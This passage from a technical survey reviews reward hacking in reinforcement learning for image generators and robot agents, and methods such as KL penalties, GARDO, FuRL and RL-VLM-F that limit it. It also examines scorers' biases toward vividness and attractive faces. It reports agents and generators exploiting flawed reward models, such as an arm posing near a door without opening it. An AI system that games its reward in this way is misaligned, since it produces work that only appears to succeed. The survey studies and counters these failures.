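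BiMI without an exploration reward remained below exploration alone in all three environments, with either scorer. With both rewards, the agents clearly beat exploration alone in Montezuma's Revenge, were about level with it in Minigrid and remained far below it in Crafter. ELLM- showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.279, 56.2 and 13.1. BiMI therefore removed much of the harm the scorers had done, but only the Montezuma's Revenge results are evidence that the instructions then helped.

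### Correcting the scorer with the agent's own failures

*FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also responded to unreliable similarity rewards, using simulated robot arms from a collection of tasks called Meta-World. In a door-opening task, an agent with a similarity reward moved its gripper to where it would be after opening the door, without touching the handle. It got stuck there and never succeeded during training.

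FuRL keeps the task reward, adds a similarity reward with a small weight and changes two things. First, it places a small trainable network on top of each of the scorer's two embeddings and leaves the scorer itself unchanged. These networks learn from pairs of images with the loss

max(0, r(worse) − r(better) + δ),

which is zero only if the better image scores higher by at least a margin δ. Images from successful attempts count as better than images from failed ones, and later images in a successful attempt count as better than earlier ones. Until the agent first succeeds, FuRL ranks images by their similarity to a picture of the goal.

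The other change helps the agent reach that first success. A second agent, which learns only from the task reward, takes turns with the main agent during each attempt. If the similarity reward has led the main agent to a dead end, the second agent can move the arm elsewhere.

Agents with the task reward alone succeeded in 37% of tests on average over ten tasks. Adding the similarity reward lowered this to 28%. Taking turns with a second agent raised it to 54%, and the full method reached 76%. With the original CLIP as the scorer, FuRL raised the average from 38% to 70%. Without the second agent, FuRL failed completely at pressing a button and opening a door.

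BiMI's scorer stays fixed during training, but FuRL's changes in response to the agent's behaviour. If the agent finds a pose that earns a false reward, FuRL uses images of that pose as examples that should score lower. However, a failed attempt can include real progress, such as a gripper on the door handle, and the loss can lower the score for that too. FuRL also needs a correct test of success and at least one successful attempt. No agent managed to insert a peg or to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, so FuRL could not correct the scorer on those tasks.

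### Comparing images instead of scoring them

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) drops both the similarity score and the task reward. A large VLM, Gemini-Pro or GPT-4V, receives two images from the agent's own attempts and a description of the goal. It describes and compares the images, then picks the one closer to the goal or answers that it can't tell. A separate network learns a reward from these choices using the Bradley–Terry formula. The agent trains on that reward and produces new images for the VLM to compare.

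RL-VLM-F did better than CLIP similarity on all seven tasks, which included opening a drawer, folding a cloth and straightening a rope. CLIP similarity worked only for balancing a pole. On six of the seven tasks, RL-VLM-F matched or beat agents trained on comparisons from the simulator's own reward. It beat them at sweeping a cube into a hole, possibly because the simulator's reward also gave points for grasping the cube, which the task does not require.

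Asking the same VLM for a score between 0 and 1 worked less well on every task. On the drawer task, the learned reward was zero throughout an expert's successful attempt, so an agent with no other reward could not learn from it. This probably happened because the VLM had scored most training images 0.

Comparisons avoid this problem because the VLM can prefer a slightly open drawer to a closed one, even if neither image shows success. The VLM gave more correct than incorrect answers on every task, and it was usually more reliable when the images differed more. Later VLM judges still give false positive rewards. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) also uses the VLM's preferences, but trains the policy on them without a separate reward network.

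The test conditions also made RL-VLM-F's task easier. In the Meta-World tasks, Wang and colleagues started the gripper close to the object and made the robot transparent in the images, so the VLM could judge only whether the object had moved. An agent therefore could not earn a reward just by holding its gripper in the right place, as the agent in the door-opening task had. On a real robot, the developer would have to edit the robot out of each image.

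BiMI's results are hard to compare with those of FuRL and RL-VLM-F. Huang and colleagues left Meta-World out of their experiments because its tasks are too short for reward errors to accumulate.

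## Keeping the generator close to where it started (2023–2026)

A developer who cannot repair a scorer can still constrain how the generator is trained. The original generator learned from real pictures and usually makes plausible ones, so a new generator that stays close to it should keep much of that quality. The most common way to keep it close is a KL penalty. Researchers have also tried penalising only suspicious pictures, smoothing the scorer's gradient, setting a separate target for each prompt and rewarding whole batches of pictures.

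Most of these methods leave the scorer's preferences unchanged, so it matters how researchers check the results. They often use a second scorer, which may give high scores to the same features as the first.

### What a KL penalty does

With a KL penalty, training maximises E[r(x)] − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref). The best distribution for this objective is

p*(x) = p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where p_ref is the original generator's distribution of pictures and the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each picture's original probability by a factor that grows with its score, and grows faster when β is small.

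The penalty is most effective against pictures that the original generator almost never made. Suppose β is 0.1 and a noise pattern scores one point more than an ordinary picture. Training then favours the pattern by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A pattern that the original generator produced once in a billion pictures would still be very rare after training.

A shortcut that the original generator already produces fairly often is harder to stop. In a hypothetical example, a prompt asks for six turtles, and the scorer gives 0.2 points more than usual both to pictures with six turtles and to very vivid pictures with the wrong number of turtles.

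| | Six turtles | Vivid, wrong number | Ordinary, wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 2% | 10% | 88% |
| β = 1 | 2% | 12% | 86% |
| β = 0.1 | 8% | 42% | 50% |
| β = 0.05 | 15% | 73% | 12% |

Changing β makes both kinds of high-scoring picture more or less common, but the vivid ones remain five times as common as the correct ones. *GARDO* states the general rule that if two pictures were equally likely at the start, the ratio of their final probabilities depends only on their scores. The penalty therefore has the same effect on a shortcut as on a real improvement.

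Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, added this penalty to policy-gradient training at about the same time as DDPO appeared. The KL between two distributions of finished pictures has no usable formula, so they replaced it with an upper bound, the sum of the KL terms for the separate denoising steps. If both generators add noise of the same size σ, the term for one step is

‖μ − μ_ref‖² / (2σ²),

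where μ and μ_ref are the means that the new and the original network predict for the slightly cleaner picture.

To test the KL penalty, Fan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 against ImageReward on the prompt "A green colored rabbit". Without the penalty, some pictures had over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. With it, the generator scored highly on both ImageReward and an aesthetic scorer. This evidence is weak because it covers one prompt and relies on scoring models. The study also had eight human raters, but they compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, and both methods used a KL penalty.

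Another of their experiments shows that the original generator is not always a good reference. For the prompt "Four roses", it tended to produce whiskey-related pictures because Four Roses is also a whiskey brand. Training against ImageReward led to pictures of the flowers and raised the average score from −0.52 to 1.12, but a strong enough penalty for moving away from the original generator would have prevented this correction.

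### Results with and without the penalty

The KL penalty remains common in newer training methods. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted GRPO to flow models, whose basic samplers add no noise after the start. It changed the sampler to add fresh noise at each step, which gave the policy gradient the random variation it needs while keeping the same overall distribution of pictures.

The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on three rewards. The first used an object detector to check counts, colours and positions on GenEval, a set of prompts about arrangements of objects. The second compared the text in the picture with the text in the prompt, letter by letter. The third was PickScore. The researchers trained on each reward with and without a penalty for drifting from the original model. They then used other scorers, including DeQA, which estimates technical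 image quality, to rate pictures for a separate set of prompts.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Result on that reward | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Objects (0.63 at the start) | No | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Objects | Yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Written text (0.59 at the start) | No | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
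| Written text | Yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore (21.72 at the start) | No | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

The object and text rewards do not measure how a picture looks overall. Without the penalty for moving away from the original generator, image quality fell sharply while the training reward rose. The penalty largely preserved quality because the original generator already made good-looking pictures.

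The PickScore run shows that scorers can miss reward hacking. Without the penalty, all the other scores rose too, but the pictures converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. The penalty prevented this collapse. Liu and colleagues suggest that PickScore overlaps with the evaluation scorers. Those scorers also rate one picture at a time, so they cannot measure a loss of variety.

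With the penalty, Liu and colleagues had to train longer to reach the same reward, and some reward hacking still occurred on certain prompts. A counting experiment in *GARDO* shows how large the penalty's drawbacks can be. Every run trained the same generator for 2,000 steps on prompts for one to nine objects.

| | One to nine objects | Ten objects (not in training) |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 28% | 1% |
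| β = 0.04 | 41% | 9% |
| β = 0.01 | 56% | 27% |
| No penalty | 77% | 28% |

The original generator almost never drew ten objects correctly, so a strong penalty held back improvement at this task just as it would hold back a rare noise pattern. Longer training might have narrowed the gap, so the table shows how much the penalty slowed learning, but not the best accuracy each setting could reach.

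### Penalising the pictures on which scorers disagree

*GARDO* keeps the penalty but applies it only to pictures whose scores look unreliable. It uses two extra scorers, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic scorer, to identify them. For each scorer, let w(x) be the share of the other pictures in the batch that picture x outscores. The uncertainty of x is

U(x) = w(x) under the training reward − average w(x) under the extra scorers.

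Suppose a picture beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 20% on aesthetics and 30% on ImageReward, an average of 25% on the last two. Its uncertainty is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. If it had beaten 80% on aesthetics and 90% on ImageReward, its uncertainty would be 0.10. The penalty applies only to the pictures with the highest uncertainty, about 10% of the batch.

The method also replaces the original generator with the current one as p_ref whenever the KL grows past a limit, or after a fixed number of updates. A third change encourages variety. If a picture scores above the group average, the update for it grows with its distance from the most similar picture in the group. Pictures that score below average get no such bonus, so the generator isn't rewarded for making bad pictures that are merely unusual.

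For the GenEval task, the results after 2,000 steps were:

| | GenEval accuracy | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.63 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 0.79 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| Penalty on every picture (β = 0.01) | 0.81 | 0.97 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO learned the task as well as training without a penalty did, and it avoided most of the damage. On HPSv3, however, its pictures scored lower than the original generator's, while pictures from training with the ordinary penalty scored higher. In the counting experiment, GARDO and the run without a penalty both reached 77%, but on ten objects GARDO reached 38% and the run without a penalty 28%.

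*GARDO* relies on scorers for its evaluation, and it also uses two of them, ImageReward and the aesthetic scorer, during training to select which pictures to penalise. It lists both among the "unseen" tests. A generator that avoids disagreement with these two scorers will naturally do fairly well on them. HPSv3 is a better check because it is not used in training, and its result is less favourable.

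Disagreement between scorers is also most informative when their faults differ. In these tests, the training reward came from an object detector or a text reader, while the extra scorers judged the picture as a whole. If the training reward were PickScore, all three scorers might rate the same vivid picture highly, so the measured uncertainty would be low. Similarly, Hong and colleagues found that training on several scorers at once only partly prevented reward hacking. Moving the reference adds a further risk, because a shortcut that is already common when the reference moves becomes part of the new reference and no longer incurs a penalty.

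*GARDO* also reports gains from a much simpler change, leaving out GRPO's division by the spread of rewards within a group, which can magnify tiny differences. In the GenEval run without a penalty, this raised HPSv3 from 6.73 to 6.91 and ImageReward from 0.73 to 0.79. Both scores were still below the original generator's.

### Resetting neurons in the critic

TDPO-R, the 2024 method of Zhang and colleagues that estimates a reward for each denoising step, restrains training in a less direct way. Its second network, the critic, takes a half-finished picture and predicts the score of the finished one. The reward for a step is

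actual final score − score predicted from that stage.

A step therefore gets a positive reward if the picture turned out better than expected from its earlier state. The critic is small, with five layers on top of the scorer's image encoder, and it learns alongside the generator.

Earlier work on reinforcement learning had found that networks gradually accumulate dormant neurons, which hardly respond to any input, and that resetting them to random values helps the network keep learning. Zhang and colleagues found that resetting the critic's dormant neurons made over-optimisation worse. Resetting all the neurons was also harmful, though less so, while resetting only the active ones at regular intervals reduced over-optimisation. They suggest that the active neurons overfit to the early stages of training, while the dormant ones limit over-optimisation.

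That explanation remains tentative. In a basic policy gradient, subtracting a prediction based on the half-finished picture does not change the average direction of the update, so the pictures the scorer rates highest stay the same regardless of changes to the critic. The resets probably affect the path training takes and its speed. Resetting the generator's active neurons in the same way made the generator lose much of what it had learned.

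Zhang and colleagues measured over-optimisation by training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on one scorer and plotting a second scorer's scores against the first's. This is fairer than comparing methods after the same number of training steps, because a slow method can seem to over-optimise less only because it has raised the training score less. At the same aesthetic score, TDPO-R had higher ImageReward scores than DDPO, back-propagation and a version of TDPO-R with a KL penalty in place of the resets. Among example pictures with aesthetic scores close to 7, those from TDPO-R varied more than those from DDPO and back-propagation, which repeated the same style, background and sunlight.

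One of the other two tests used HPSv2 for training and PickScore for evaluation, and the other swapped them. Both scorers started from CLIP, so the same shortcut could raise both scores. ImageReward, which started from BLIP, is somewhat more independent of the aesthetic scorer. The main comparisons included no human ratings.

### Smoothing the scorer's gradient

With back-propagation, a generator can exploit tiny changes to a picture that raise the score without visibly improving it. Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, compare this with adversarial attacks, in which a barely visible change to a photograph makes a classifier give the wrong answer. They propose to train on the lowest score in a small neighbourhood of the picture:

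r_flat(x) = min r(x + δ), over all changes δ smaller than ρ.

Finding the exact minimum would be slow, so the method takes one small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest:

r_flat(x) ≈ r(x − ρ · ∇r(x) / ‖∇r(x)‖).

Suppose picture A scores 0.30, and no tiny change lowers its score below 0.29. Picture B scores 0.33, but a tiny change lowers its score to 0.25. B gets the higher reward in ordinary training, while A gets the higher flattened reward. Kim and Sim make a similar small change to the generator's weights before computing each update. The scorer doesn't need retraining.

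The idea rests on a link between reward hacking and sharpness, defined as r(x) − r_flat(x). Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT against HPSv2 and measured sharpness during training. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. However, the measurements came from successive stages of training, and two quantities that both drift over time will correlate even if neither affects the other.

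Experiments with the flattened reward provide more direct evidence. The table shows results on the HPSv2 test prompts, including runs that use Prabhudesai and colleagues' back-propagation method.

| | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| DRaFT-LV, flattened | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.191 |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
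| Prabhudesai and colleagues, flattened | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

The flattened reward improved all three scores, including the one closest to the training reward. This suggests that it also made training more effective, since a method that only prevented exploitation would probably lower the training score. The largest gains came where the ordinary run had barely improved on the original generator. On Stable Diffusion 3, a stronger model, the PickScore gains were at most 0.2 points.

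Seventeen people also compared pictures from two larger generators, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3. They preferred the flattened versions for looks in 57% to 65% of cases and for matching the prompt in 57% to 68%. Kim and Sim acknowledge that the study is too small for firm conclusions, but the scorers also rated the flattened versions higher.

Flattening should work best against fragile patterns such as fine noise. It would keep nearly all of a broad preference for vivid colour if the score rises gradually with saturation, because all the pictures close to a vivid one are almost as vivid and score almost as high.

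### A separate target for each prompt

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (May 2026) starts from the fact that the highest achievable score depends on the prompt. A good picture of a grey wall may never score as high as a good picture of a sunset. If training keeps raising the wall picture's score, the generator will eventually have to add features that have nothing to do with walls.

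The paper writes the usual loss as a constant C minus the weighted scores, and blames the use of one C for all prompts. Strictly speaking, a constant has no effect on the gradient. The practical problem is that this loss falls with every further increase in the score, whatever the prompt allows. The proposed method, PG-OT, sets a target instead:

1. The original generator makes 50 pictures for each prompt, and four scorers rate them.
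2. The method keeps the scores of the pictures that no other picture dominates. One picture dominates another if it scores at least as high on every scorer and higher on at least one. The remaining scores form the Pareto front.
3. During training, optimal transport matches new pictures that fall short of the front to points on it, so that the total squared distance between their scores is as small as possible.
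4. Back-propagation through the last two denoising steps moves each picture's scores towards its target.

The loss is a squared distance, so its gradient shrinks as a picture's score approaches its target. The first targets are scores that the original generator has reached, so this stage keeps the generator within a known range without a KL penalty.

Of the four scorers, CLIP matched human choices in 60% of cases and HPS in 73%, compared with about 88% for the two newer ones, ICT and HP, across two sets of human choices. During training, GPT-4o checks sample pictures at intervals for early signs of collapse. If it finds any, training continues from an earlier saved version without the scorer responsible. In a test on 200 examples, GPT-4o's judgments matched those of human experts 90.5% of the time. Once only ICT and HP remain, the targets come from the best pictures in the current batch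 and can rise above the original front.

On a standard set of prompts, 48.0% of PG-OT's pictures beat those of the original generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, on both ICT and HP. The best alternative, training on HP alone, reached 36.2%. On all four scorers together, the figures were only 17.1% and 13.7%. ICT and HP were the scorers used in training, so the first comparison is little help in detecting faults they share. ICT and one of the two data sets used to rate the scorers came from the same earlier paper, whose first author also led this one.

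The human evaluation is therefore the more important result. Ten annotators compared pictures for 300 prompts, judging both appearance and fidelity to the prompt. They preferred PG-OT to the original generator in 76% of cases, to training on a weighted sum of all four scores in 80%, and to training on HP alone in only 61%. Much of the benefit may thus come from using a better scorer, and a smaller part from the targets. Pairwise comparisons also cannot show whether the pictures for a prompt have become more alike.

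### Rewards for batches of pictures

Rewarding pictures one at a time does nothing to prevent mode collapse. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, reward the generator for how closely a set of its pictures resembles a set of real ones.

Their reward is the negative of FID, which compares the average and spread of features that a recognition network extracts from the pictures. With a single feature, the formula would be

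FID = (m − m_real)² + (s − s_real)²,

where m is the average and s the standard deviation. Suppose the real pictures have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A generator that always makes the same perfectly average picture has an FID of 1. A generator with the same average and the right spread has an FID of 0, so collapsing to one picture now lowers the reward.

FID usually requires about 50,000 pictures, far too many to generate for every update. Li and colleagues keep a smaller set of generated pictures and replace a random 1% of it with new pictures of the same classes. They then recompute FID and give every new picture the result as its reward. From time to time, they use the current generator to make a fresh set. The method takes little enough computation to use in training, but the reward is coarse because a poor picture gets the same reward as the good ones added with it.

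The experiments used SiT, a generator that takes one of 1,000 ImageNet categories instead of a text prompt. Training with FID as the reward lowered the generator's FID from 8.30 to 5.77. When the same generator was trained with ImageReward scoring single pictures, its FID rose to 34.26, the pictures lost variety and strange rainbow patterns appeared. This comparison favours the new method because only that method was trained on FID. A second distance, computed with a different recognition network, is a better test, and it also improved, from 230 to 165. Li and colleagues support these figures with example pictures but not human ratings.

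FID compares the two sets only as a whole, so the score would stay the same if the generator drew horses when asked for zebras and zebras when asked for horses. It also requires real pictures for the generator to imitate, which are easier to find for fixed categories than for unusual prompts such as a dolphin riding a bike.

*Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards* (2026) therefore combines both kinds of reward, for generators that build a picture piece by piece. Each picture receives a CLIP score, an HPS score and a third term based on FID:

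FID of the batch without the picture − FID of the batch with it.

The third term is positive if the picture brings the batch closer to the real pictures, so each picture gets its own reward for variety. The CLIP and HPS terms can detect a horse in place of a zebra, but they also reintroduce the biases of those two scorers. The FID term limits a shortcut only if the shortcut shifts the features that the recognition network measures.

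## Colours, lighting and faces that preference scorers favour (2025–2026)

Restraining the generator does not change the scorer's preferences. In 2025 and 2026, researchers looked more closely at which colours, styles and faces raise a score, and where these preferences come from. They also had to ask whether the preferences are errors, since people may like bright, polished pictures.

### Colour, brightness and detail

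Preference scorers differ in the look they favour. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) associates HPSv2 with reddish tones, PickScore with purple and ImageReward with overexposure. It presents these as known tendencies and does not measure the colours.

In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared nine scorers on inpainting, which means filling in a masked part of a picture. For each prompt, they trained the generator to make a scorer's highest-scoring candidate more likely and its lowest-scoring candidate less likely. Only the scorer changed between runs. Training with HPSv2 led to images with bright light, busy compositions and vivid colours, while training with PickScore led to dim light, simple compositions and muted colours.

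Which scorer improved quality more depended on the generator. For BrushNet, which already makes vivid pictures, training on PickScore's choices raised GPT-4's average rating on one test set from 79.4 to 82.7, while training on HPSv2's choices raised it only to 79.9. For FLUX.1 Fill, which makes plainer pictures, HPSv2 did slightly better, raising the rating from 83.9 to 84.7, compared with 84.2 for PickScore. A scorer's bias can therefore offset the opposite bias in a generator. Combining the scorers came close to the better of the two with both generators, but Yuan and colleagues still saw some reward hacking.

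Detail can also lower a score. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, ICCV 2025) used a language model to add detail to short prompts, then generated pictures from both versions with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo.

| Scorer | Short prompt | Expanded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.340 | 0.326 |
| BLIP matching score | 0.831 | 0.757 |
| ImageReward | 0.955 | 0.914 |
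| HPSv2 | 0.277 | 0.276 |
| PickScore | 22.03 | 22.01 |
| LAION aesthetic | 6.56 | 6.78 |

Ba and colleagues explain the drop by treating CLIP's cosine as

(information shared by image and text) / √(information in text × information in image).

Suppose the text contains 4 units of information and a simple picture contains 9, with 3 units in common. The score is 3/√(4 × 9) = 0.5. A richer picture with 16 units, 3.2 of them shared with the text, scores 3.2/√(4 × 16) = 0.4, although it shows slightly more of what the text describes. The formula is only an analogy, because the length of an embedding does not measure information, but it illustrates why a short caption matches a crowded picture poorly. An expanded prompt can also add things the user never asked for, in which case the picture should score lower against the short prompt. The drop is also tiny for HPSv2 and PickScore.

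Their remedy is the two scorers that PG-OT later used, ICT and HP. ICT gives full marks to any picture that contains what the text describes, whatever else it shows, and HP ranks pictures without using the text. HP ranked the new, detailed pictures above older ones from PickScore's data set in 100% of cases, but this ranking came from the researchers' own assumption that the new pictures were better. On pairs with real human votes, HP agreed with people 65% of the time and PickScore 75%. Better evidence for HP comes from a study in which ten annotators compared pictures for 300 prompts. They preferred pictures from the generator trained with HP to the original generator's in 71% of cases, and to those from a generator trained with PickScore in 62%.

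### Taste or shortcut

If people like vivid pictures, a scorer that rewards vividness is matching their taste rather than making an error. There is some evidence that scorers' choices match people's preferences. Xu and colleagues had Stable Diffusion 1.4 make 64 pictures per prompt and let a scorer choose one. On real users' prompts, people preferred ImageReward's choice to an ordinary picture in 73% of comparisons, PickScore's in 72% and the first HPS model's in 67%.

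The same preference can also be a real taste or a shortcut, depending on how far it is taken. Suppose people like a picture more when its saturation rises by 20% and less when it rises by 60%, but the score keeps rising. A scorer trained only on pictures in the lower range has learned a real taste. That taste becomes a shortcut when training pushes the generator past the saturation level where people stop agreeing with the score.

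The most direct test would raise only a picture's saturation or exposure in small steps and collect scores and human votes at each step. If both peaked at the same level, the scorer would match human preference for that property. None of these studies ran that test. The nearest evidence comes from votes on trained generators, prompts that ask for an unfashionable look, and edits to faces.

In Xu and colleagues' study, the pictures that the first HPS model picked had an average ImageReward score of 0.63. Pictures from a generator trained with ReFL averaged nearly the same, 0.61, but people preferred them to ordinary pictures less often than they did the HPS picks. The score alone is therefore a poor guide to human preference. Training can make a generator produce new pictures that exploit the scorer, while selection is limited to pictures the original generator already makes.

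### Scoring a picture under opposed prompts

Shen and colleagues collected human ratings of FLUX.1-dev, a strong open generator, after training it in several ways with HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2. Their own method, semantic relative preference optimization (SRPO), scores each picture twice, with opposed words in front of the prompt:

reward = f · (C₁ − C₂).

Here f is the picture's embedding, C₁ is the embedding of the text with a wanted description, such as "Realistic photo", and C₂ is the embedding of the text with an unwanted one, such as "CG Render".

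In a hypothetical example, a picture scores 0.30 with the first description and 0.28 with the second, so its reward is the difference, 0.02. A red tint that adds 0.05 to both scores doesn't change the reward. Natural skin texture that raises the first score to 0.32 and lowers the second to 0.26 increases the reward to 0.06.

This is close to goal-baseline regularisation, which also measures an image along the line between two sentences. But SRPO has no target on that line, so moving further always raises the reward. The subtraction also cancels most of the reward for showing what the prompt asks for, since that raises both scores. Shen and colleagues can keep some of that reward by giving the two terms different weights. In one variant, the reward is f · (k·C₁ + (1 − k)·C₂). The weights add up to 1, so anything that raises both scores equally, including the red tint, raises the reward by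 the same amount.

SRPO also trains the early denoising steps as well as the last few. It can do this because its Direct-Align component adds known noise to a finished picture, which lets the method recover a clear picture in one step even from a very noisy one. In a test with PickScore, annotators saw three versions of each picture and marked the one that looked most over-processed. They most often chose the version trained only on the last quarter of the steps.

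Ten trained annotators and three experts then rated pictures for 500 prompts on prompt matching, realism, detail and aesthetics.

| | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | Rated excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | 0.289 | 1.115 | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 1.195 | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 1.178 | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO (policy gradient) | 0.297 | 1.218 | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align alone | 0.294 | 1.223 | 3.9% |
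| SRPO | 0.289 | 1.118 | 29.4% |

Every method that raised the HPSv2.1 score lowered the share of pictures rated excellent. This is evidence against the taste defence, at least for a generator as good as FLUX. It also fits Ba and colleagues' suggestion that scorers can improve weak generators but degrade strong ones. However, the declines are small, and this measure covers only the top of the rating scale.

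SRPO's large gain came without any rise in HPSv2.1 score. The opposed prompts probably produced the gain, since Direct-Align alone did not help. The result also depends on the annotators' criteria, which rewarded realism and detail, because SRPO trained for realism. SRPO's control words worked best when they were common in the scorer's training data, as "painting" was. The rarer "Cyberpunk" produced grid-like flaws.

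### Prompts that ask for an unfashionable look

A prompt can make clear that the user wants something most people dislike. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, took 300 ordinary captions and had a VLM rewrite them to ask for qualities that annotation guidelines call bad, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or a gloomy mood. Ten generators made one picture from each original caption and one from each rewritten version. The scorers had to pick the picture that fitted the rewritten prompt. A large VLM, which agreed well with human raters, provided the correct answers.

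| Scorer | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 97% |
| CLIP | 91% |
| PickScore | 85% |
| ImageReward | 76% |
| HPSv2.1 | 57% |
| HPSv3 | 38% |

BLIP and CLIP could handle the prompts without preference training, so the prompts were not too hard for models of this kind. HPSv3 did worse than chance because it tended to score the conventional picture higher even when the prompt asked for the other one.

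Real photographs gave a similar result. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 deliberately blurred, grainy or otherwise unconventional photographs and wrote two captions for each, one that included the style and one that left it out. A generator made a clean picture from the caption without the style. When HPSv3 scored both pictures against the caption that included the style, the clean picture still scored 5.9 points higher than the photograph on average, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 15. The gap was about 8 points for photographs with extreme exposure. This is the closest any of these studies came to testing exposure, but the two pictures also differed in content, and one was a photograph while the other was generated.

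Image generators can pick up the same tendency. DanceFlux is a version of FLUX trained with HPSv2.1 and CLIP as reward models. For about 64% of the rewritten prompts, the picture it made from the rewritten prompt matched that prompt no better than the picture it had made from the ordinary caption.

Guo and colleagues argue that the scorers work as their developers intended, and that the mistake is aiming for a single standard of beauty. But HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 take the prompt as input and are used to reward images for following it. When the user asks for a dark picture, they are wrong to score a bright one higher, even if most people prefer it.

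### Preference mode collapse

In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (CVPR 2026), Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) name a form of reward hacking "preference mode collapse". The generator converges on a narrow range of high-scoring pictures, for example with one style, similar faces or constant overexposure, though each picture may still look good. They attribute this to the scorer's biases, unlike ordinary mode collapse. In one of their examples, a prompt for minimalism produced an oily, over-rendered picture that HPSv2.1 scored highly and a person did not.

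Their test, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts that explicitly ask for different things, with 800 for each of four measures:

- Identity: the average cosine similarity between embeddings of the generated faces. Lower is better.
- Style: an estimate of how much of a collection of real paintings the generated ones cover, relative to other real paintings.
- Layout: one minus the average overlap between objects' positions in pictures made from the same prompt.
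- Tone: the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast across pictures, added together.

The tone measure does not depend on whether the dim pictures came from the prompts that specified dim light, so random variation would also raise it.

The remedy, directional decoupling, adds a correction to the scorer's text embedding e. With the generator frozen, it learns one vector b for all prompts and forms e₊ and e₋ by adding b to e or subtracting it, then rescaling to length 1. The guided embedding is

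e₋ + ω(e₊ − e₋), with ω = 1.5.

The generator then trains for 20 steps with the similarity between its pictures and this embedding as the reward. If b is short, the rescaling has little effect and the guided embedding is about e + 2b. The new reward is then roughly the old one plus a bonus for pictures whose embeddings point in the direction of b.

The method chooses b to raise the guided score of pictures from the untrained generator. Chen and colleagues describe b as a correction for the scorer's bias, but nothing in its training identifies a bias. It plausibly captures what the untrained generator's pictures have in common in the scorer's embedding. The bonus would then reward the generator for staying near those pictures, somewhat like a KL penalty.

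All the trained versions of FLUX in this table used HPSv2.1 as their only scorer.

| | HPSv2.1 | Identity (lower is better) | Style | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| Directional decoupling | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
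| DanceGRPO with the learned vector | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |

Flow-GRPO lost more than half of the original tonal variety and three quarters of the style coverage. The comparison with directional decoupling is not quite fair, because the two policy-gradient methods also raised the score further. However, a version of Flow-GRPO trained on both HPSv2.1 and CLIP matched directional decoupling's score of 0.343 and was still less varied, with 0.133 for style and 0.316 for tone. Directional decoupling therefore seems to do more than stop optimisation early. The evidence is weaker for DanceGRPO with the added vector, because its HPSv2.1 score ended barely above the original generator's.

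Twenty evaluators also chose which model best showed the requested variety. For tone, they chose directional decoupling 33.7% of the time, the original FLUX 26.7%, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. For overall preference on ordinary prompts, directional decoupling received 48.2% of the choices among five models.

### Faces

Editing one feature of a picture isolates that feature's effect better than comparing generators does. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) changed 40 facial attributes, one at a time, in 100 portraits and scored the resulting 16,000 pictures with a neutral caption. For four of the five preference scorers, "attractive" was the attribute most strongly correlated with the score, at 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. Its correlation for the fifth, ImageReward,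 was 0.30. CLIP and the LAION aesthetic scorer did not show this pattern.

Editing an image towards "attractive" changes several features at once and might also affect image quality, so Mannering and colleagues scored unedited photographs with HPSv3. The correlation was still 0.35 in two separate collections.

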